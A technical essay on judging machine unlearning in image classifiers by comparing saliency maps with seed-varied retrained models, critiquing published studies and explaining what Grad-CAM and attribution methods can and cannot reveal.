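Perfect agreement is not a good target either. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating image unlearning, measures the distance between an unlearned and a retrained model in weights and in outputs, where smaller is better and zero means identical. A second retrained model would not reach zero, so the threshold has to come from the spread between models retrained with different seeds, measured with the same pictures, layer, target class and score.

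### Ranking the unlearned model among retrained ones

Put the unlearned model in a group with *k* retrained models, which makes *k* + 1 networks. For each pair of networks, average the similarity of their maps over all the pictures in one image group, and call the result s(i, j). Each network's typicality is its mean similarity to the other *k*:

m(i) = (1/k) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(i, j)

If the unlearned model were just another retrained model, each of the *k* + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the lowest m, so the unlearned model would have it with probability 1/(k + 1). This holds for any similarity score, however the scores are distributed. But each retrained model's average must include its similarity to the unlearned model. If the averages cover only the other retrained models, the networks are not all treated alike, and the probability is only approximate.

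The conventional significance level of 0.05 requires 1/(k + 1) = 0.05, so *k* = 19. *Surrogate time series*, a guide to tests that compare a recorded signal with artificial ones, gives the same rule: 19 comparison sets for a one-sided test and 39 for a two-sided one. A one-sided test fits here because the concern is that the unlearned model may be unusually *unlike* the retrained ones. For the small CIFAR-10 network of Fan and colleagues, retraining 19 models would take just under 14 hours. For larger networks, retraining that many is often impractical.

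With three retrained models, the unlearned model comes last by chance one time in four, and with five, one time in six. Even groups this small can show the size of a gap. If all ten pairs of five retrained models have correlations between 0.58 and 0.67, and the unlearned model reaches only 0.30 with each of them, few readers will attribute that to an unlucky seed. But that judgement assumes that seeds rarely produce such outliers, and five networks are too few to confirm it. For the same reason, *Surrogate time series* discourages counting how many standard deviations a result lies from the average.

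An analyst can reach 0.05 with fewer training runs by testing more than one unlearned model. Suppose the analyst trains two original models with different seeds, unlearns each, and adds both to a group of five retrained models, which takes seven full training runs. If unlearning worked perfectly, each of the 21 possible pairs of networks would be equally likely to take the two lowest places, so the probability that both unlearned models come last would be 1/21, or about 0.048. The two must come from separate originals, although *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* reports that varying only the unlearning seed is widespread. The test can miss incomplete unlearning if both unlearned models retain the same traces of the forgotten data, because their similarity to each other raises both averages and may lift one of them out of the bottom two places.

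#### Ranks for single pictures

*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test on networks that recognise the same person across cameras. For each forgotten picture, the test ranks the model's loss (its error measure) among the losses of reference models that never trained on the picture. It then averages the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is interchangeable with the references, the expected average is exactly 1/2. With five references, the average cannot be below 1/12, or about 0.083.

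To check the test's sensitivity, they deliberately left some of the people who should have been forgotten in the training data. The average over everyone didn't show the leak when 2% were left in, only when 5% were. But even at 2%, sorting people by their own average rank put all 14 of those left in among the first 15 of 676. A good average could also hide a few remembered pictures when comparing saliency maps, so an analyst can rank the pictures by map similarity and look for a cluster at the bottom of pictures that should have been forgotten.

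The sample size for a claim about the unlearning method is the number of independently trained networks, not the number of pictures. All two hundred pictures pass through the same few networks, and one network with an unusual seed may rank low on most of them.

#### When the test finds nothing

An unlearned model in the middle of the ranking may match the retrained ones, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) makes the general point that 19 comparison sets fix the false-alarm rate at 0.05 but leave the chance of detecting a real difference unknown. Running the original model through the same test gives some idea of that chance, since it should rank last.

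To claim a match, the analyst has to state in advance how large a gap would be harmless, and then show, with enough networks, that the real gap is smaller. The original model offers a natural scale:

recovery = (u − o)/(r − o)

Here *u* and *o* are the unlearned and original models' mean similarities to the retrained models, and *r* is the retrained models' mean similarity to one another. Recovery is 0 for a procedure that changes nothing and 1 for one that does as well as retraining. When *r* and *o* are close, the fraction becomes unstable and the check has little power.

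### Distance from the original is a different quantity

Some evaluations, such as the Attention Shift score of Pujol Vidal and colleagues, measure how far the maps have moved from the original model's. Suppose the original map is (1, 0, 0), the retrained map is (0, 1, 0) and the unlearned map is (0, 0, 1). The retrained and unlearned maps are equally far from the original, but they do not overlap with each other. A network with random weights would also score well on distance from the original.

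For any ordinary distance *D*, such as the root mean square difference between two maps, the triangle inequality limits what a shift can reveal. With O for the original, U for the unlearned and R for the retrained model:

|D(O, U) − D(O, R)| ≤ D(U, R) ≤ D(O, U) + D(O, R)

If the unlearned and retrained maps have both shifted by 0.3 from the original model's map, the distance between them can be anything from 0 to 0.6. If the shifts are 0.1 and 0.3, the maps must differ by at least 0.2. Comparing the sizes of the shifts can therefore prove a mismatch but can't confirm that the maps agree.

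Distance from the original model is still useful when combined with closeness to the retrained models. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, argue that comparing unlearned models only with retrained ones is too strict, because such a test also detects harmless side effects of the unlearning procedure. They also cite a 2025 result by Yu and colleagues that gradient-based unlearning cannot be equivalent to retraining if it ignores the path of the original training. They propose a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original.

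When the maps come from single networks, the unlearned model's maps may resemble those of its own original simply because the two models share a seed. A fairer comparison uses originals trained with other seeds. If the unlearned model's maps are closer to those originals' maps than to the retrained models' maps, the resemblance is much more likely to come from the forget set.

### The whole procedure on invented numbers

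All the figures in this example are invented. An analyst wants to test two unlearning methods, A and B, that should make a CIFAR-10 network forget automobiles. She trains an original model and five retrained models, applies each method to the original, and fine-tunes another copy of the original on the retain set as a control. Every saliency map uses truck as the target class. She draws 200 pictures at random for each group and compares the raw 4×4 grids, before ReLU, by Pearson correlation. A weight-randomisation test has already shown that these maps depend on the network's weights.

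The table gives each network's mean similarity to the five retrained models. For the retrained models, it gives their mean similarity to one another.

| Picture group | Retrained | Original | Fine-tuned | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten automobiles | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Automobiles no network trained on | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Retained trucks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

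She looks first at the original model. Its agreement score on forgotten automobiles is 0.44, compared with 0.62 among retrained models, a gap large enough for the comparison to detect a failure. On trucks, its score nearly matches theirs, as it should.

Next she ranks method A's model alongside the five retrained ones. On forgotten automobiles, the retrained models average 0.61, 0.63, 0.59, 0.62 and 0.58, and method A's model averages 0.55. It ranks last, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Its recovery, the share of the gap it has closed, is (0.55 − 0.44)/(0.62 − 0.44), or about 0.61. On trucks, the retrained models' averages range from 0.66 to 0.72. Method A's average of 0.68 is within that range, so there is no sign of general damage.

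However, fine-tuning closes 0.56 of the gap, and the 0.01 difference in similarity between it and method A is too small to attribute to anything method A adds. Both would have passed a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which would not have shown how close they are.

Method B changed the maps the most. On forgotten automobiles, its maps have a correlation of only 0.30 with the original network's, compared with 0.58 for method A, so a score based on distance from the original would rank B first. But B's similarity to the retrained models is 0.36, which is lower than the original network's. The score for its truck maps has also fallen to 0.41, so the most likely explanation is that B damaged the whole network.

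The result for method A is still inconclusive. The easiest next step is to train a second original model with a new seed, apply method A to it, and check whether the two unlearned models rank as the lowest two of seven.

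## What published comparisons found

Published comparisons are much simpler than that invented example. The table lists four studies that computed saliency maps for both a retrained model and unlearned ones. None reports how much the maps of two retrained models differ, and only Pujol Vidal and colleagues scored their maps.

| Study | What the network should forget | Pictures mapped | Comparison |
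|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One of ten people | One figure of forgotten faces | By eye |
| *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* | One CIFAR-10 picture | One forgotten, one retained | By eye |
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | 5,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures | Three cases | By eye |
| Pujol Vidal and colleagues | How to count people | A test set of unstated size | Two scores, and by eye |

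### Class forgetting: maps of a forgotten face

Chen and colleagues picked ten celebrities at random from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell them apart. They then used two methods of their own to make the network forget one of the ten. Boundary Shrink adds noise to each photograph of that person to find which other person the network mistakes it for, and then fine-tunes the network on that wrong label. Boundary Expanding gives the network an extra output, trains it to assign the person's photographs to that output, and then deletes the output.

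Chen and colleagues show saliency maps for the original model, the retrained model, and two models unlearned with Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding. The face is highlighted in the original model's map but not in the retrained model's. After Boundary Shrink, the map highlights only the background. Boundary Expanding also moves the highlighting off the face, but less completely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model's output contains hardly any information about the forgotten photographs.

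The maps don't support such a strong conclusion. Two maps can both leave the face unhighlighted while highlighting different regions, and Chen and colleagues don't report a score that would show whether this happened. They also don't mention repeating the comparison with another seed.

They also do not specify which class the maps explain. Their retrained model recognises the other nine people in 99.06% of new photographs, which would be difficult from backgrounds alone, so a map of its own prediction would probably highlight the face. The maps therefore more likely explain the forgotten person's score. That score has no learned meaning in the retrained model, so an unlearned model need not reproduce the retrained model's heat on the background.

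Pretraining further complicates the comparison. The original model started as a pretrained ResNet-50, for which Chen and colleagues cite the VGGFace2 paper, so it had probably already trained on many faces, perhaps including the forgotten person's. Chen and colleagues describe the retrained model as trained from scratch but don't say whether it started from the same pretrained weights.

The most useful map would have been of the network fine-tuned on the other nine people. As on CIFAR-10, its forget accuracy suggested clean removal (here exactly 0%), but the membership inference attack still succeeded at a high rate. A map of this network would have tested whether saliency can detect a failure that accuracy misses. If the heat had moved off the face in this map as well, heat on the background would not be a sign of successful forgetting.

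Results for the two methods also vary between implementations. In *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran both on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 83% after Boundary Expanding and 19% after Boundary Shrink. Chen and colleagues, using a different network, had measured 8.96% and 5.94%. Because accuracy varies this much, the maps in one figure may not be typical of either method.

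Two other studies of faces found a similar shift, but mapped only the original and unlearned models. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, a network had to forget two classes. On faces from those classes, the original model's maps highlighted the eyes, while the unlearned model's maps were scattered. Both models highlighted the eyes on retained faces, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the change. The paper used a retrained model to set the target for the membership inference attack, but did not include that model's maps in the comparison.

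Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, also present face maps from before and after unlearning as confirmation that their method works. The method, MU-Mis, minimises this quantity on the forgotten pictures:

‖∂f_c/∂x‖² − ‖∂f_c′/∂x‖²

Here *x* is the picture, f_c is the score for its own class, and f_c′ is the score for another class. The first term measures how strongly f_c responds to changes in the pixels. Grad-CAM also uses the gradient of f_c, but at a later layer. Training the network to shrink such gradients will probably change the map even if the network still holds the information, which makes the map a poor independent check. Cheng and colleagues had already retrained networks for their accuracy tables, so adding those networks' maps would have taken little extra work.

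### Sample forgetting: a few pictures at a time

*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* reports results for unlearning a single CIFAR-10 training image. Its figure shows saliency maps for that image and one retained image, produced by a ResNet-18 before unlearning, after retraining, and after each of five unlearning methods.

Retraining moved the highlighted area in the deleted picture's saliency map slightly downwards, and the paper's own method, IAU, produced a similar small shift. The map changed far more under Amnesiac Unlearning, which fine-tunes on random labels, and Bad Teaching, which uses an incompetent "teacher" network to induce forgetting. The paper presents these large changes as a risk because unusual behaviour on a deleted picture can draw attention to it.

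On the retained picture, IAU's map closely matched the shape of the retrained model's, while the other methods' maps shrank or stayed the same. The paper counts this in IAU's favour, but the evidence is weak. Deleting one picture out of tens of thousands should hardly affect how a network handles another picture. Most of the difference between the original and retrained models' maps of the retained picture probably comes from the randomness of training, which an unlearning method could match only by luck. Leaving that map unchanged would also be a good result.

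The methods also rank differently on the maps than on the paper's attack test. Unrolling SGD, which tries to reverse the gradient steps that the forgotten data caused, shifted the heat considerably on both pictures. But when the researchers deleted a random 5% of the training data, the success rate of a membership inference attack on Unrolling SGD differed from the rate on the retrained model by 13.98 points, the smallest gap of the five methods, compared with 20.10 for IAU and about 65 for Amnesiac Unlearning and Bad Teaching. The paper's explanation is that Unrolling SGD also erases information that the deleted picture shares with others of its class. The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because the maps were made after deleting one picture and the attack was run after deleting 5% of the data.

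Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues unlearned 5,000 images. Their method identifies neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, resets up to 30% of the network's parameters to random values, and then retrains only those parameters on the retain set. They illustrate the result with images of a bird from the forget set, an automobile from the test set, and a ship from the forget set paired with its nearest neighbour in the retain set.

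The original model recognised the bird with 0.999 confidence, while the retrained model called it a cat with 0.777 confidence, so this picture is a good choice for testing the effect of forgetting. The unlearned model also called it a cat, with 0.901 confidence. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues describe this as forgetting in line with the retrained model, but the agreement they cite is in the predicted label. They describe the unlearned model's map as more diffuse than the original's but don't compare it with the retrained model's map. Their caption calls the original map sparse while their main text calls it broad, which shows that descriptions by eye can be unreliable.

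For the automobile, the maps of the unlearned and retrained models look alike. Both follow the car's edges and body lines, while the original model's map is almost blank. However, the unlearned model's confidence was 0.672 and the retrained model's was 0.991. A saliency map explains one class score, but confidence also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so two models can have similar maps and very different confidence.

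It is also unclear whether this match reflects forgetting. All three models trained on thousands of cars, but not on this one. The original and retrained maps could easily differ for reasons other than the forget set, such as the seed or the retrained model's shorter training. The maps come from layer1, the first group of residual blocks, which in this modified ResNet-18 still works at the full 32×32 resolution. Early layers respond strongly to edges, so two maps may both trace the car's outline mainly because the models received the same image. A randomisation test at that layer would have helped settle this.

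The forgotten ship and its retained neighbour have a cosine similarity of 0.998 in the original model's features. After unlearning, the heat on the forgotten ship shrank from a broad area across the hull and its surroundings to a few small spots, and the model's confidence fell below even the retrained model's. On the retained ship, the heat stayed on the hull but became more diffuse, and the model still labelled the image correctly. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as limited collateral damage, though one pair of images can only illustrate that claim.

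### A harbour camera that should stop counting people

The study by Pujol Vidal and colleagues is the most informative of the four because it scores the maps and includes a retrained model in the same table. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on which score is used.

#### The task

The data are 1,069,428 thermal images from a camera above a public harbour front, recorded over 188 days. Annotators had drawn a box around each person, bicycle, motorcycle and vehicle. The original model takes an image and outputs a single number, the total count of all four. To make it forget people, Pujol Vidal and colleagues subtracted them from the labels:

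old label = people + bicycles + motorcycles + vehicles

new label = bicycles + motorcycles + vehicles

The label for an image with three people, a bicycle and a van therefore changes from 5 to 2. The retrained model starts from random weights and trains on the new labels. The training data keeps all its images, so the retrained model has trained on images of people and may even have learned to detect them to leave them out of the count. This is forgetting a task, which would not satisfy someone who wanted their own image erased.

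Pujol Vidal and colleagues compared four unlearning methods. Fine-tune continues training the original model on the new labels. Prune first removes the 95% of weights with the smallest absolute values, while Reinit gives those weights new random values. Confuse adds random noise to the convolutional weights. Prune, Reinit and Confuse adapt successful entries in the 2023 NeurIPS competition, and all four methods end with training on the new labels. The original and retrained models each trained for 10 epochs, and the unlearned models trained for 3 more.

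#### The two scores

The maps come from SIDU, the masking method that needs no target class. *Heatmap Coverage* is the share of a map's heat that falls inside the boxes for a given kind of object, averaged over *N* images:

HC = (1/N) · Σⱼ sum(Hⱼ ⊙ Mⱼ) / sum(Hⱼ)

Hⱼ is the heatmap for image *j*. Mⱼ is a mask with the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Pujol Vidal and colleagues calculate coverage separately for people and for the retained objects.

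*Attention Shift* measures how far an unlearned model's maps have moved from the original model's:

AS = (1/N) · Σⱼ std(Hⱼ,unlearned − Hⱼ,original)

The standard deviation, std, is taken over all the pixels of the difference between the two maps.

A four-cell map shows how the scores work. Suppose the original map is (4, 3, 2, 1), with a person in the first cell and a bicycle in the second. Coverage is 4/10 = 0.4 for people and 0.3 for bicycles. If unlearning changes the map to (1, 6, 2, 1), coverage of people falls to 0.1 and coverage of bicycles rises to 0.6. If it changes the map to (1, 3, 2, 4) instead, coverage of people also falls to 0.1, but the heat moves to the background and coverage of bicycles stays at 0.3. Attention Shift is about 2.1 in both cases because it depends on how much the values change, not where the heat goes.

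#### The results

The first two columns of results measure counting error. MAE is the mean absolute error, and RMSE is the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | Coverage of retained objects (×10⁻³) | Coverage of people (×10⁻³) | Attention Shift (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0430 | 3.3170 | 3.903 | 3.977 | – |
| Retrained | 0.5531 | 0.8877 | 3.299 | 1.223 | 2.085 |
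| Fine-tune | 0.6112 | 0.9522 | 6.827 | 2.802 | 1.426 |
| Prune | 0.6128 | 0.9526 | 6.434 | 2.511 | 1.391 |
| Reinit | 0.5693 | 0.9090 | 5.464 | 2.214 | 1.486 |
| Confuse | 0.5866 | 0.9327 | 7.632 | 1.989 | 1.492 |

The original model's error is high, presumably because it still counts people, whom the new labels leave out. The next table shows how much of the gap between the original and retrained models each method closes, for both the error and the coverage of people. For example, Fine-tune closes (3.977 − 2.802)/(3.977 − 1.223), or 43%, of the gap in coverage of people. The table also includes two ratios calculated from the same results.

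| Model | Gap in MAE closed | Gap in coverage of people closed | Coverage of retained objects, relative to retrained | Coverage of people divided by coverage of retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Retrained | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tune | 96% | 43% | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| Prune | 96% | 53% | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| Reinit | 99% | 64% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| Confuse | 98% | 72% | 2.3 | 0.26 |

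The first two columns together provide the best argument in this literature for examining saliency maps. All four methods nearly match retraining on counting errors, but they close between 43% and 72% of the gap in heat on people. The three purpose-built methods close more of that gap than plain fine-tuning does. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that traces of the unlearned pattern remain, which the counting errors alone would not have suggested.

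Coverage of retained objects suggests the opposite. The original model's coverage was fairly close to the retrained model's, at 1.2 times its value, but every unlearning method moved it further away, to between 1.7 and 2.3 times. Pujol Vidal and colleagues treat higher coverage as better, so Confuse, which moved it furthest from the retrained model, counts as the best result. They write that unlearned models can concentrate heat on the target objects better than fully retrained models do.

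The study judges saliency maps at once by how closely they match the retrained model's and by how well they highlight the right objects. Of the four methods, Confuse matches the retrained model best on people and worst on everything else. More heat on bicycles and vans may well be desirable in a counting network, but all four methods beat the retrained model at highlighting the right objects, so it can't be the standard for that aim.

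The higher coverage has at least two possible explanations other than better unlearning. The first is that the unlearned models trained for 13 epochs in total and the retrained model for 10, and longer training may concentrate the heat. Training another copy of the original model for 3 more epochs on the old labels would have tested this. The second is that boxes can overlap. Pujol Vidal and colleagues point out that bicycles often come with riders, and where a rider's box overlaps the bicycle's, heat on the rider's legs can count towards both.

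The ranking changes again in the last column, which divides coverage of people by coverage of bicycles. If a method doubles the heat on all labelled objects, coverage of people doubles too, even if the network gives people no more weight relative to bicycles. The ratio removes this effect. On this measure, Fine-tune, Prune and Reinit are all close to the retrained model's 0.37, and Confuse has overshot it. It is hard to say which measure is right, since a lower ratio can come from less heat on people or from more heat on bicycles. But the claim that Fine-tune has closed only 43% of the gap depends on which measure is used.

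#### What the scores leave out

Even for the unlearned models, less than 1% of the heat falls on labelled objects of any kind, partly because the objects are small and the camera is high up. The natural baseline is the share of the image inside the boxes, because a uniform map would have that coverage. Pujol Vidal and colleagues don't report this share, so readers can't tell whether the retrained model's 0.12% coverage of people is below, equal to or slightly above the baseline.

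The retrained model has the highest Attention Shift, from which Pujol Vidal and colleagues infer that the other models still attend somewhat to people. But part of the difference is probably due to the random seed, which only the unlearned models share with the original. Training a second original model with a new seed would show how much of the 2.085 comes from the seed.

By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the unlearned and retrained maps for Confuse is at least 2.085 − 1.492 = 0.593 and at most 2.085 + 1.492 = 3.577. The ranges for the other three methods are nearly identical, so Attention Shift doesn't establish which method came closest to retraining. Pujol Vidal and colleagues could have answered that question by applying the same formula directly to the unlearned and retrained maps, which they already had.

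The study has one retrained model and one model per unlearning method, so the difference between closing 64% and 72% of a gap could be due to the random seed. The larger difference between 43% and 72% is more suggestive of a real difference, but how much results vary between seeds is unknown.

Their example images are another reason not to judge by eye. The averages for people indicate that the retrained model had forgotten them better than the unlearned models, but the example images suggest the opposite. By their description, the heatmaps of both the original and the retrained model have significant heat around people, and those of the unlearned models have less.

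### Before-and-after maps

Several studies compare maps only before and after unlearning. These comparisons can show that a map changed, but researchers have to decide for themselves how much it should have changed.

Chang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to find the neurons in one fully connected layer that matter most to a class, and then disconnect them. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model's maps still highlighted the main shape but had noticeably more pixels counting against the class, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign of successful unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the maps changed relatively little and highlighted the main object both before and after unlearning, although accuracy on the forgotten class had dropped to 1%. They suggest that a network with many classes has fewer spare neurons, so disconnecting a few is enough. That may be true, but they counted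 a changed map in the method's favour without counting a nearly unchanged one against it. Maps from retrained models would have provided a target for both datasets. Chang and colleagues had retrained models for their accuracy tables, where these scored 0% on the forgotten class.

He et al. blend each forgotten picture with retained pictures from other classes and fine-tune the network to give each blend the retained picture's label. In one example, a blend of a bird and a butterfly, the saliency map highlights the bird's wings before unlearning and the butterfly afterwards. However, the network trained on blends like this during unlearning, with "butterfly" as the correct answer, so the shift confirms that it learned the labels it was trained on. Comparing maps of the bird alone from the unlearned model and a retrained one would better test whether the unlearned model forgot the bird.

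For retained pictures, the usual goal is that the map stays unchanged after unlearning. Gogineni and Nadimi (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, checked class activation maps for such changes to explain a loss of accuracy. The original amnesiac unlearning method stores the weight updates from every training batch and later subtracts those from batches that contained forgotten data. Their partial version stores and subtracts only some of each update. After LeNet, a small network, had forgotten one handwritten digit, its accuracy on the other digits was 65.90% with the original version and 96.86% with the partial one. The maps were consistent with this result, as some important regions had become unimportant under the original version but were preserved under the partial one. The comparison lacked a retrained model, but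 this matters less when maps are used to diagnose damage.

#### A case where the right place is known

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. In *Illuminating the Black Box*, Hoang (2025) put a white 4×4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 3% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with "airplane" as the attacker's target label. The trained network labeled 96.51% of pictures with the square as airplanes. Unlike a forgotten face or bird, the square has an exact location, so it is clear which heat should disappear from the saliency map after unlearning.

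Hoang's Trigger Attention Ratio divides the heat on the square by the heat on the object:

TAR = Σ(heat in the trigger region) / (Σ(heat in the object region) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Unlearning combined training on clean pictures with gradient ascent on the poisoned ones. Hoang computed saliency maps for five poisoned test pictures after every epoch to monitor progress. The ratio fell from 1.876 to 0.604, and the attack's success rate fell to 5.52%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 82.49% to 82.06%.

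The drop in the ratio is large, but 0.604 is not obviously low. Hoang doesn't explain how to draw the object region. If it is everything outside the square, a uniform map would have a ratio of 16/1,008, or about 0.016, and 0.604 would mean the square still receives 38% of the heat. A smaller object region would make the result look better. The study has no retrained model, although this network has only about 624,000 parameters and would take little compute to retrain without the poisoned pictures. A white square in a corner may attract some heat even in a clean network, and that amount would be the right target for the ratio.

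### Transformers and vision-language models

Some recent work on transformers compares models' internals without using saliency maps. *SIEVE* (2026) presents a method for making a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, forget selected associations. The paper finds that the original and unlearned models have highly similar attention weights in the last two layers, and interprets this as a sign that the change was local and did not disrupt the model. The face studies instead treated a changed "attention map" as a sign of success. The two results don't conflict, because the maps in the face studies were saliency maps rather than attention weights.

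*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the features of the original, unlearned and retrained models layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same set of pictures. In its examples from CIFAR-100, the early layers remained very similar in all three models, and most of the differences were in the later blocks. Unlearning did not necessarily bring the model's features closer to those of the retrained model. The paper concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the retrained model's internal representations.

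*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar split for models that handle both pictures and text. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained data, 132 (78%) were closer to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy than the original model was. Their internal activations had not moved towards the retrained model's in the same way. The paper presents this result, together with a test of how easily the forgotten knowledge could be recovered, as its strongest evidence that matching a retrained model's scores is different from matching the model.

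## What a match or a mismatch implies about the network's internals

Grad-CAM maps a network's last convolutional layer by multiplying the layer's features by the weights the head gives them, and the map shows only the result. Two networks' maps can therefore match or differ whether or not their features are the same. Simple algebra proves this for a standard ResNet.

### How the head alone can move the map

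Let wₖ be the head's weight for channel *k* and the target class, and *b* the head's constant for that class. A head that averages each channel over the grid and then adds up the weighted averages gives the score

y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Raising one cell of channel *k* by a small amount raises the score by wₖ/Z times that amount. Every gradient in the channel is therefore wₖ/Z, and so is their average, αₖ. Before ReLU, the map is

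L(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

The factor 1/Z is the same for every channel and disappears when software scales the map. This leaves a sum of products of weights and features, so changing the weights changes the map even if every feature stays the same. Draelos and Carin compare this kind of network to a regression whose inputs are the features. The map corresponds to the products w·x, and a product of 1 could come from a weight of 1 and a feature of 1, or from a weight of 0.25 and a feature of 4.

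In the earlier 2×2 example, with the wheel at top left and the headlight at bottom right, head weights of 1 and 0.25 gave raw values of 1 and 0.25. Suppose an unlearning procedure changes only these weights, to −1 and 1. The raw values become −1 and 1, ReLU sets the first to 0, and the peak moves to bottom right. The two raw maps have a Pearson correlation of −0.65. The automobile score drops from 1.25 to 0, which could easily be low enough for the network to predict another class.

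An analyst would see a large change in the prediction and the map, even though the activations in both channels are the same as before. Restoring the old weights brings back the old score and map. Chen and colleagues found that the saliency map no longer highlighted a forgotten face. A change in the network's head could have caused this, although fine-tuning can change the features too.

### The same map from different features

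A second network has a single channel, with a 4 at top left and a 1 at bottom right, and a head weight of 1. The channel's average is 1.25, so the score is also 1.25. All four gradients are 0.25, so the map is 1 at top left and 0.25 at bottom right. The score and the map are identical to the original network's.

The features differ, however, because the original network has separate channels for wheels and headlights, while the second network combines them. For example, one picture might have a single wheel and another a headlight in each of the four cells. The original network's channel averages are 1 and 0 for the first picture and 0 and 4 for the second, so a new head could easily separate them. In the second network, both pictures give an average of 1, so no head that receives only this average can distinguish them.

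Maps can also match when the models differ in features that the head ignores. Suppose the original network has a third channel, which responds to number plates and has a weight of zero for every class. It affects no score and no last-layer map, but a new head could use it. The ResNet-18 that Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 passes 512 features to its head, which turns them into ten scores, so at least 502 independent combinations of those features have no effect on any score. Even if an unlearned and a retrained model had identical maps for all ten classes, the maps would not show what information either model stores in those combinations.

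### Earlier layers and other heads

Maps from earlier layers still depend on the head. If Fₘ is the *m*th feature that the head receives and Aₖ is now a channel of an earlier layer, the chain rule gives

∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ · ∂Fₘ/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Changing the head weights changes these gradients, and usually the map, even though the earlier layer's activity stays the same. Selvaraju and colleagues describe αₖ as a partial linearisation of the network downstream of the chosen layer. Using an earlier layer therefore doesn't remove the head's influence, and it adds every layer between it and the head as a possible cause of a mismatch.

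If the head has a separate weight for each cell, Grad-CAM can also miss a change in the head. In the earlier example, the wheel channel had weights of 0 at top left and 1 in the other three cells. Changing them to 3 at top left and 0 elsewhere keeps the average the same, so Grad-CAM gives the same map, even though the wheel's contribution to the score rises from 0 to 12. HiResCAM's map changes, but it is a product of weights and features, so, like Grad-CAM's, it can't be used to separate a change in the weights from a change in the features.

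When the head has several fully connected layers, its response to a channel also depends on which of its internal units are active, which varies from image to image. The head can still change the saliency map, but its weights no longer give a simple formula for that change.

### Location without a reason

Each cell of the map adds up the contributions of all the channels, so the map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap that correctly covers a cat is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Their finer-grained variant, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the stripes, but it failed the weight-randomisation test.

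Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model both label a forgotten woman's photograph with the same colleague's name, and both maps highlight her eyes. The retrained model may do this because the two women wear similar glasses. The unlearned model may have kept its features for her eyes and changed only its classification head. Editing the glasses out of the photograph would help separate these explanations, because it should change only the retrained model's answer.

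Saliency maps are more useful when the competing kinds of evidence are in different parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained one network to tell doctors from nurses on a biased set of pictures from a search engine, and another on a more balanced set. Both correctly labelled a photograph of a nurse, but the first network's map highlighted the face and the second's highlighted the short sleeves. On other photographs, the first network mistook doctors for nurses, and its maps highlighted the face and hairstyle. The maps showed a real difference between the networks even though both had labelled the nurse correctly. If the second network had relied on a surgical mask instead of sleeves, both maps would have highlighted the face.

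### Impossibility results for other saliency methods

Some saliency methods have stronger mathematical properties than Grad-CAM, but these properties do not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user who has only the integrated gradients or SHAP values for a picture may do no better than guess how the network would respond to a small change in it, such as whether the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter.

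The proof depends on two properties of these methods. The first is completeness. As in layer-wise relevance propagation, the saliency values have a fixed sum, which here is the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for some baseline, often a black image. The second is *linearity*. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone. The networks under consideration must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way elsewhere, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks. For any test based only on the saliency values, the worst case over such networks satisfies

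specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is another name for a test's power, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding no effect. A test with 80% sensitivity would therefore have a false-alarm rate of at least 80%.

A picture with one pixel illustrates the problem. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is black. Completeness requires its saliency to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Suppose one network's score rises from 0 at black to 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. The pixel's saliency is then 1, even though a small change in brightness has no effect on the score. Suppose another network's score starts at 1, falls to 0 at 0.5, and then climbs steadily, passing 1 at 0.8. Any small change in the pixel's brightness now changes the score, but its saliency is 0.

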